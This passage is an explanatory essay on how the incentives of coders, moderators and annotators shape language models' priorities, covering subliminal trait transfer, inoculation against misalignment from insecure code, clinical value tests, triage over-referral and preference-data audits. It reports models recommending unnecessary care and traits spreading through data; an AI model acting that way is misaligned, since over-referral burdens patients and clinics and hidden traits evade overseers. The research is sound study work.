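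An explanation also has to be one the model can connect with the behaviour. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. But a similar association between an assistant called Alice and capital letters worked less well.

The result closest to the case of institutional records comes from the original work on insecure code. Models showed less broad misalignment when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for teaching purposes. The code still had security flaws, but the reason for writing it had changed. Tan and colleagues think the request worked as an inoculation. The result is evidence that the apparent origin of data affects how far a habit spreads, at least in the language models tested.

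Inoculation isn't a complete remedy, because some instructions at test time still brought out the malicious behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper by Wichers and colleagues with the same main title, found that a prompt protects better if it strongly elicits the unwanted trait from the untrained model. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to elicit harmful traits, perhaps because the untrained model refused, and that the researchers had to try ten rewordings to find a stronger prompt.

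In the earlier example, an engineer gave a model the payment difference behind each code and could then set that difference to zero for new patients. Inoculation applies a similar idea to language models. For example, a hospital could begin each training file with "The coder earned more for severe diagnoses". If the Bob result holds here, this sentence would work better than naming a payment scheme the model knows nothing about.

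### From laboratory data to hospital files

In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately planted a trait or searched for data that would produce one. Kim and colleagues say they did not test naturally arising biases. Applying these results to hospital files or moderators' removals relies on an analogy that is stronger in some respects than in others.

The strongest evidence concerns selection. Clinicians choose which tests to run, moderators choose which comments to remove, and annotators choose between answers they didn't write. The experiments show that choices alone can change a model's behaviour outside the task, even when nothing in the chosen material refers to the change.

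The weakest part of the argument concerns shared weights. Owl preferences and judges' preferences passed from one model to another when both came from the same base or family, but researchers mostly failed to detect them otherwise. A human coder shares no weights with the model, so subliminal learning from numbers is weak evidence of what people's records can do. The selected comparisons of Aden-Ali and colleagues are better evidence because they affected unrelated models. However, a program scored every comparison against one trait and kept the highest-scoring ones, and no payment rule selects records so precisely.

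When people make the records, preferences are more likely to spread through what the records imply about those people, as training on insecure code suggests. This effect should be stronger when a record reveals more about its maker. A moderator's written reasons for removing mild criticism may suggest a thin-skinned authority, and a model could carry that manner into other conversations. A single extra diagnosis code for anaemia looks like any other code and suggests very little about the person who entered it.

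A software recorder may share a base model with the model that learns from its records. This could be true of a hospital's coding tool and the model later trained on its codes, or of an AI judge and the chatbot it scores. The laboratory conditions then apply much more directly than they do to human recorders. A preference that the coding tool picked up from billing data could reach the new model through codes that auditors would consider correct.

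Real recorders are also less consistent than artificial ones. The owl-lovers always said "owl", whereas coders respond to payment to different degrees, and many of their files leave them no choice. Kim and colleagues' results with half-trained curators suggest that such inconsistency weakens transfer. Companies also mix records with many other kinds of data, while most of the experiments trained small models on one dataset at a time. On this evidence, a human recorder's habit could plausibly spread to unrelated tasks, but it would probably be weaker there than in the task the model was trained for.

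### A direct test with paid coders

A hospital and a laboratory could together test whether preferences learned from records spread to other behaviour. They would give the same patient files to two randomly assigned groups of coders, one earning a flat fee and the other a bonus for severe diagnoses. They would then train separate copies of one language model on each group's codes and ask the copies to describe damaged cars for insurance claims. In half the claims, a more severe description would get the claimant a larger payout, and in the other half a milder one would.

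The table shows how a model trained on the bonus group's codes should differ from one trained on the flat-fee group's codes, depending on what it has learned.

| What the model learned | New patient files | Cars, severe description pays more | Cars, mild description pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit confined to coding | More severe codes | No difference | No difference |
| A general preference for severity | More severe codes | More severe descriptions | More severe descriptions |
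| A preference for whatever pays | More severe codes | More severe descriptions | Milder descriptions |

Several of the controls in the owl experiment would be useful here. A second flat-fee group would show how much two models differ when the coders' incentives are the same. Another model could learn from flat-fee codes after a program had raised the severity of random entries until severe codes were as common as in the bonus group. If that model described cars the same way as the bonus group's model, the frequency of severe codes would be enough to explain the result without the coders' pattern of choices.

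Two further versions of the experiment would test these explanations. In the first, each training file would begin with either a true sentence about how the coder was paid or a placebo sentence about coding. If only the sentence about pay reduced the spread to cars, the apparent origin of the codes would matter. In the second, a program built on the same base model would be trained to favour well-paid codes and would then do the coding. If its preference spread and the human coders' did not, the likely reason would be the shared weights.

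The researchers would need to train each version several times. In one of Kim and colleagues' settings, the owl preference reversed, but the reversal did not recur when they repeated the training. Using old billing files from before and after a price reform would be cheaper than hiring coders, but a model could also learn from any changes in patients or treatment between the two periods.

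## How to measure a model's priorities and trace them to its records

The experiment with paid coders would begin with two sets of records that differ in a known way. A hospital that buys a finished language model has no such pair and usually can't see the training records. It can still measure the model's priorities by giving the model decisions in which good reasons conflict. If the developer has published some of the data, researchers can also search it for preferences that might explain those decisions. To show that the data caused the decisions, somebody has to change the data and retrain the model.

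### Fifty dilemmas without a correct answer

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces ValuePrism, a test built from 50 clinical dilemmas. Each describes a patient and offers two medically reasonable recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. Physicians reviewed 110 cases drafted by a language model and rejected 60.

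Every recommendation has a tag for each of four values from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding foreseeable harm) and justice (balancing individual and public good fairly). The tag is +1 if the recommendation promotes the value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Each of the two recommendations is worse than the other on at least one value.

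The researchers infer a person's or model's priorities with a version of the coder's choice rule, in which the four values replace evidence and payment:

P(recommendation 1) = sigmoid(sum of weight × difference for the four values)

A value's difference is its tag for recommendation 1 minus its tag for recommendation 2. Software finds the four weights that best fit the choices across all 50 dilemmas. The table applies the rule to the psychiatric case, using invented weights and invented tags for discharge.

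| Value | Hold | Discharge | Difference | Weight | Weight × difference | Share of priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 | 0.8 | −1.6 | 67% |
| Beneficence | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 21% |
| Nonmaleficence | +1 | −1 | +2 | 0.2 | +0.4 | 7% |
| Justice | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 5% |

The total is −0.8, so this decision-maker would choose the hold 31% of the time. To get the shares in the last column, the researchers divide each weight by 0.262, take the exponential and rescale the results to add up to 100%. They chose 0.262 because it best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers. This scaling widens the differences between weights, so autonomy has half the total weight here but a 67% share.

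Twenty-five American physicians answered each of the 50 dilemmas once, and 12 language models answered each one ten times. In 24 of the dilemmas, neither recommendation got more than 70% of the physicians' votes. Eleven of the 12 models gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the dilemmas, and the models' answers varied no more on dilemmas that divided the physicians more.

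The concern is that when many patients consult the same model, nearly all of them get the same judgement, instead of the range they would get from different doctors. The 12 models together varied about as much as the physicians did. These results don't show that a model is more rigid than a doctor, since nobody asked any physician the same question ten times.

Eight of the models had priorities within the physicians' range, meaning they were no further from the physicians' combined profile than 95% of individual physicians were. The other four were GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Autonomy made up 6% to 13% of their profiles, compared with 44% of the physicians' combined profile. Under a different statistical method, the same four and several others were outliers, so whether most models are within the range depends partly on the method.

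The choices seem reasonably reliable. Rewording the sentences about values changed fewer than 9% of the recommendations from three models, compared with 3% when the researchers asked again without rewording. Reversing the meaning of those sentences changed 23%. The models therefore responded more to content than to wording, though they still kept most of their original recommendations when the meaning was reversed.

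The value profiles are less reliable. When eight other physicians tagged the recommendations again, they agreed with the original tags 70% of the time. With the new tags, the models' order by distance from the physicians stayed much the same, but only two of the 12 models kept the same ranking of the four values. A hospital can therefore put some trust in a finding that a model's decisions differ from those of physicians, but much less in a finding that it ranks justice above nonmaleficence. The physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres, so their range may differ from that of doctors elsewhere.

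### When models recommend more care

Dilemmas can't show whether a model recommends too much care, because both options are defensible. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used cases with an expected answer. For each patient, five models and ten physicians decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see someone in person, and needed a test or referral. The majority vote of three physicians on the original description counted as correct.

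Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. They often did so even more when the researchers rewrote the patient's description, for example to sound more emotional or uncertain. GPT-4o was correct on 91.7% of the original cases, compared with 90.5% for the physicians, but lost about 10 percentage points when the description was emotional. Some rewrites may have changed the medical information, so the researchers also looked only at cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. In those cases, GPT-4o still lost an average of 3.6 points across all the rewrites and two other models lost 13 or more, while the physicians gained 0.8.

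All five models are several generations old, and the physicians had an advantage because physicians' votes set the standard for scoring. The study is still useful because it measures a priority with practical consequences. A triage system that sends too many people to a clinic adds to the workload it was meant to reduce.

A recommendation for unnecessary care can have two causes. The model may overestimate how likely the patient is to be seriously ill, or it may consider a missed illness much worse than a wasted visit. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, separate these by asking a model for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. If missing an emergency is R times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the model should refer a patient when

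probability of emergency > 1 / (1 + R)

The threshold is 17% when R = 5 and 67% when R = 0.5. A model's R is the value that best explains which patients it refers, given its own probability estimates. Across GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models, the default R varied widely, but every model treated missed emergencies as worse than unnecessary referrals.

An earlier study had found the opposite pattern in ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that caught only 48% of emergencies and referred about 10% of other cases. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, and found that it was good at ranking patients by risk. Telling it to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times worse than an unnecessary referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%. They couldn't reproduce the service because OpenAI hasn't disclosed its instructions and safeguards.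 Given the contrast with *Sense and Sensitivity*, it would be a mistake to say that AI in general recommends too much care, or too little.

None of these studies shows where the priorities came from, and the same choices would fit several explanations. A model might send too many people to a doctor because hospitals' records come from a system that pays for visits, because annotators preferred cautious answers, because health websites end with advice to see a doctor, or because the developer told it to avoid legal risk. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that developers train models to be generally helpful and harmless without considering clinical trade-offs, but they didn't test this.

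### Finding preferences in the data

A reward model's training data contain thousands of choices but few reasons for them, so researchers have developed several ways to summarise what the choices have in common. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) has a language model propose rules to explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output", then merges similar rules, tests each one against the data and keeps the best. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) also has a language model guess the reasons, then groups them into broad categories. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) classifies each text by the human value it expresses. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) first looks for ways the two answers in each pair differ, then checks which differences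 predict the choice.

| Audit | What goes in | What comes out | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findeis and colleagues | Comparisons, often fewer than 100 | A short list of rules in plain English | A language model used the rules to predict other choices |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena | 21 categories, such as clarity and humour | 50 people picked the likeliest reasons for other people's choices |
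| Obi and colleagues | 6,501 texts labelled by hand, then about 410,000 labelled by a classifier | The share of texts that express each of seven values | People judged 84% of 500 classifier labels correct |
| Movva and colleagues | Comparisons from seven datasets | Up to 32 features per dataset, with their effects on the choice | They predicted choices, compared features with annotators' own reasons and asked three outside researchers |

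To test extracted rules, Findeis and colleagues reversed every choice in a dataset, so that a language model relying on its own preferences would usually be wrong. GPT-4o alone matched 27% of the reversed choices. With rules extracted from 65 comparisons, it matched 66% of a separate set, so the rules must have contained information from the data. But the researchers acknowledge that several lists of rules may fit equally well, and that a rule can match people's choices without being their reason. The coder's files present the same identification problem.

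Vodrahalli and colleagues found that over 89% of the 4,469 preferences GPT-4o suggested fell into their 21 categories. They describe this as capturing over 89% of the variation in preferences between people, which is a different quantity. In the human check, people chose GPT-4o's suggestion more than 70% of the time and "other reasons" about 8% of the time, so the suggestions are plausible. But these people were explaining strangers' choices, so neither they nor GPT-4o would be likely to notice if the original annotators tended to pick whichever answer appeared first.

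Obi and colleagues found that 37% of the hand-labelled texts expressed information seeking, 31% wisdom or knowledge, and only 3% justice or rights. All of these texts came from Anthropic's early dataset, and the researchers counted both preferred and rejected answers. If someone asks for a recipe, both answers probably count as information seeking, whichever one the annotator chose. These percentages therefore describe what the conversations were about. To show what annotators valued, the researchers would have to compare the preferred answers with the rejected ones.

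Movva and colleagues' method is the most useful for tracing a preference to a recording process, because it separates what annotators could choose between from what they chose. For each pair of answers, software converts both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then describes each difference with about four of 32 features. A language model names the features, for example "uses emojis". A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

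These features predicted choices with a score of 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model whose reasoning nobody can read scored 0.77. In Community Alignment, 60% of the annotators' written explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four features chosen at random.

The strongest preference in Chatbot Arena was against refusals, which lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. The researchers read examples and found that many of the refused requests were toxic. Jokes helped answers win on Reddit and hurt them in Anthropic's data, so a developer who mixes datasets may be training on contradictory preferences.

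Auditors can also misread a result if they look only at the feature's name. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, although most annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. In the examples, the mentions of sustainability had little to do with the question. A reward model might still learn to penalize such mentions even in answers to people who asked about sustainability.

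### Change the records, retrain and measure again

An audit suggests which preference in the data might explain a model's choices. A retraining test can show whether it does. Suppose a developer suspects that its chatbot sends too many people to a doctor because it pays annotators per comparison, and hurried annotators pick the answer that sounds safest. The test has four steps:

1. Randomly assign annotators to payment per comparison or per hour, and give both groups the same questions and answers.
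2. Train copies of the same starting model on each group's choices.
3. Repeat the training several times with each group's data, to see how much the results vary by chance.
4. Give every copy the same triage cases and clinical dilemmas, and compare their choices.

Suppose the copies trained on the per-comparison group's data recommend an unnecessary visit in 30% of cases, the other copies in 22%, and repeated training on the same data changes the figure by about 2 points. The way the developer paid annotators then explains most of the 8-point gap. If physicians recommend an unnecessary visit in only 10% of cases, the 12-point gap between them and the second set of copies must come from something both groups share, such as the guidelines, the candidate answers or the model's earlier training. For the dilemmas, the developer should compare the recommendations directly, because converting them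 into value profiles adds uncertainty from the tags.

Movva and colleagues came close to such a test. They took the Chatbot Arena comparisons in which people had most clearly chosen unsafe content over a refusal, swapped the preferred and rejected answers, and retrained a small reward model. On a safety test where random guessing scores 25%, the original reward model scored 8.9%. After 1,000 swaps, it scored 46.2%, with no significant change in its other abilities. This is good evidence that those choices made the reward model favour unsafe answers. A comparison with 1,000 random swaps would show how much of the gain came from the particular choices they reversed.

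The experiment changed the labels directly, so it can't show why Arena's users chose as they did. They may have been testing the models' limits, or the site may attract people who dislike refusals. The experiment also stopped at the reward model. Later training can make a preference stronger or weaker, so the developer in the example would still have to train the chatbot and measure its recommendations.

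Only a developer can run the full test on a commercial model. Outsiders can use open models, but a payment rule may have a different effect on a model trained on different data. Each test also checks only one suspicion, so a developer with ten would need ten changed datasets and repeated training on each. An audit saves money by showing which suspicions have some support in the data.

### Four remedies and their costs

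Once a developer or hospital knows that a recording habit affects a model, it can replace the labels, collect records that don't depend on the habit, include the habit in the model, or tell users about it.

| Remedy | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Time from people qualified to judge the labels | The new labels contain the new judges' habits |
| Recording at random or for everyone | Extra tests or reviews, mostly of ordinary cases | An affordable sample contains few rare cases |
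| Modelling the recorder | Data on who made each record and under what conditions | A habit that all recorders share stays hidden |
| Disclosure | Testing, repeated for each new version | The model still behaves the same way |

Relabelling can work quickly, as the 1,000 swaps show. When Movva and colleagues applied the same correction to Chatbot Arena's public ranking of models, the ratings of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. But relabelling can also shift a bias elsewhere, as when engineers use illness instead of cost as the label and then measure illness by billing codes. Somebody also has to decide which labels are wrong. Few people would defend votes for toxic content, but a company that reversed its users' votes on politics would be replacing their values with its own.

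Recording at random addresses the selection itself. If a hospital tests everyone, or moderators read a random sample of comments, a record no longer depends on someone's suspicion. The drawback is mostly wasted effort. At the rate Park and colleagues estimated for Reddit in 2020, moderators who read 1,000 random surviving comments would find about 43 violations, perhaps only one or two of a particular kind. When people compare chatbots' answers, the equivalent is to control which answers they see. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, but PRISM's answers differed mainly in tone and in whether the model engaged at all, while Community Alignment's differed more in content and values. A developer can check how the answers differ before paying for any judgements.

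A developer who models the recorder keeps the original labels and estimates what each recorder contributed to them. Movva and colleagues did this for formatting. They estimated that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators, unlike the majority, preferred paragraphs to lists. Adding each annotator's preference to the model, using at most 16 of their conversations, improved its predictions of their choices by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but it came from a single feature. The researchers chose a feature that seemed safe to personalise, since a model that also learned each user's politics could tell people what they already believe.

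The method works only if the people who produced the records have different preferences. If every annotator preferred lists, the data couldn't show whether lists were better or merely popular with annotators. The same limit applies to the repeated questions that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend and to the calibration tasks listed in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

A small random sample is probably the best place for a hospital to start, because the other remedies depend on it. Unless someone has independently established the condition of some patients, the hospital can't tell whether new labels are better than old ones or whether a model of the recorder has corrected for the recorder's influence by the right amount. Disclosure costs the least, and it may be the only option for a hospital that buys a finished model.

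### Labels for values

From January 2025, US rules required vendors of certified health-record software to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supplied, including who paid for it, what data it was trained on and how well it worked. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the US health department finalised a rule on October 26, 2026 that drops this requirement.

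Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues (2026) want a different kind of disclosure. In *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*, they describe a 60-year-old man with back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that is paid for each service recommends a scan, while one tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and physical therapy. Doctors could defend either recommendation, so neither looks like an error, and the patient can't see whose interests influenced it.

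Goldberg and colleagues doubt that training clinical AI on more health records, a popular proposal, would help, because records of what doctors did also reflect financial incentives, workload and poor knowledge of what patients wanted. A model trained on more of them could reproduce those patterns. Their argument is weaker if the records come from institutions with different incentives and the model receives those incentives as inputs, because engineers can correct for them. Even then, engineers can't recover a patient's wishes from a file that doesn't record them.

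One proposal is to give each system a "Values In the Model" label. Clinicians, patients, insurers, ethicists and others would answer a large set of cases in which values conflict, and the label would show how often the system agreed with each group's majority. It might show, for example, that a system usually agrees with insurers when they disagree with patients. The label would also state whether the developer deliberately trained the system to favour a certain payment model. Developers would need new cases from time to time because published ones end up in training data.

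*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) was a first attempt to collect data for such labels. Four models recommended treatment for two patients and rated how aggressive their recommendations were, from 1 to 5. With no stated preference from the patient, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2. When the patient did state a preference, every model acknowledged it every time, but the ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. A label based on what models write about patients' wishes would therefore have overstated how much those wishes changed the recommendations.

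The study is too small to fill in a real label. GPT-5.2 scored 4 in cardiology and 3 in oncology. Basu takes this as a reason for separate labels for each specialty, but only one patient represented each specialty. Nobody checked the models' self-ratings against a clinician's. Basu also says the cause of the difference is unknown and could lie in the training data or human feedback.

A value label would describe how a tool makes decisions, adding to the abandoned list of 31 facts, which described where the tool came from. Someone tracing a priority to its source would need both as a starting point for a retraining test.

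### Whether human feedback matters more than records

Isaac Kohane, a professor of biomedical informatics at Harvard, led the work on value labels, according to the University of Minnesota Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*. He is also one of the researchers behind ValuePrism. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) summarises his view that biased data matter, but that values enter more deeply when human feedback teaches a system how to respond and whose perspective to put first.

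*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024), a review that Kohane co-wrote, offers some support. OpenAI used about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, an early model that followed instructions. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion, so the contractors' work had a larger effect on the model's behaviour than a hundredfold increase in size.

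According to the same review, values enter at every stage, including the choice of data and the instructions given to a finished model. In its main example, GPT-4 recommended growth hormone for a 14-year-old boy whose short stature had no clear medical cause when it was told to answer as a doctor, but gave reasons to refuse the treatment when told to answer as an insurer's representative. The model had learned both points of view, and the prompt determined which one it used. The example shows how easily a user can change a model's priorities, but it gives little evidence of whether records or feedback set the default.

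It is also unclear whether clinicians can reliably teach a model their priorities by example. Kohane decided which patient in each of 200 simulated pairs should come first, then compared his decisions with those of three models. Agreement fell in the harder cases. When he showed the models some of his decisions, GPT-4 agreed with him more often, but Claude agreed less often and became less consistent. These were 2024 models, the examples were in the prompt instead of the training data, and Kohane was the only judge. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) proposes collecting such decisions from a much wider range of professionals and members of the public.

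His view is plausible for chatbots, since the feedback stage turns a model that continues text into one with a usual way of answering. It doesn't apply to models that compute risk scores from insurance claims, such as the algorithm that ranked patients by cost, because they aren't trained on this kind of feedback.

For chatbots, a developer could test the claim by giving ValuePrism's dilemmas to the same model before and after feedback training. A model that has only learned to continue text may not answer a question directly, but the developer can compare the probabilities it assigns to the two recommendations. If training on more hospital records shifted those probabilities and feedback training reversed the shift, Kohane would be right about that model. If the shift remained after feedback training, the records would matter more than he suggests.
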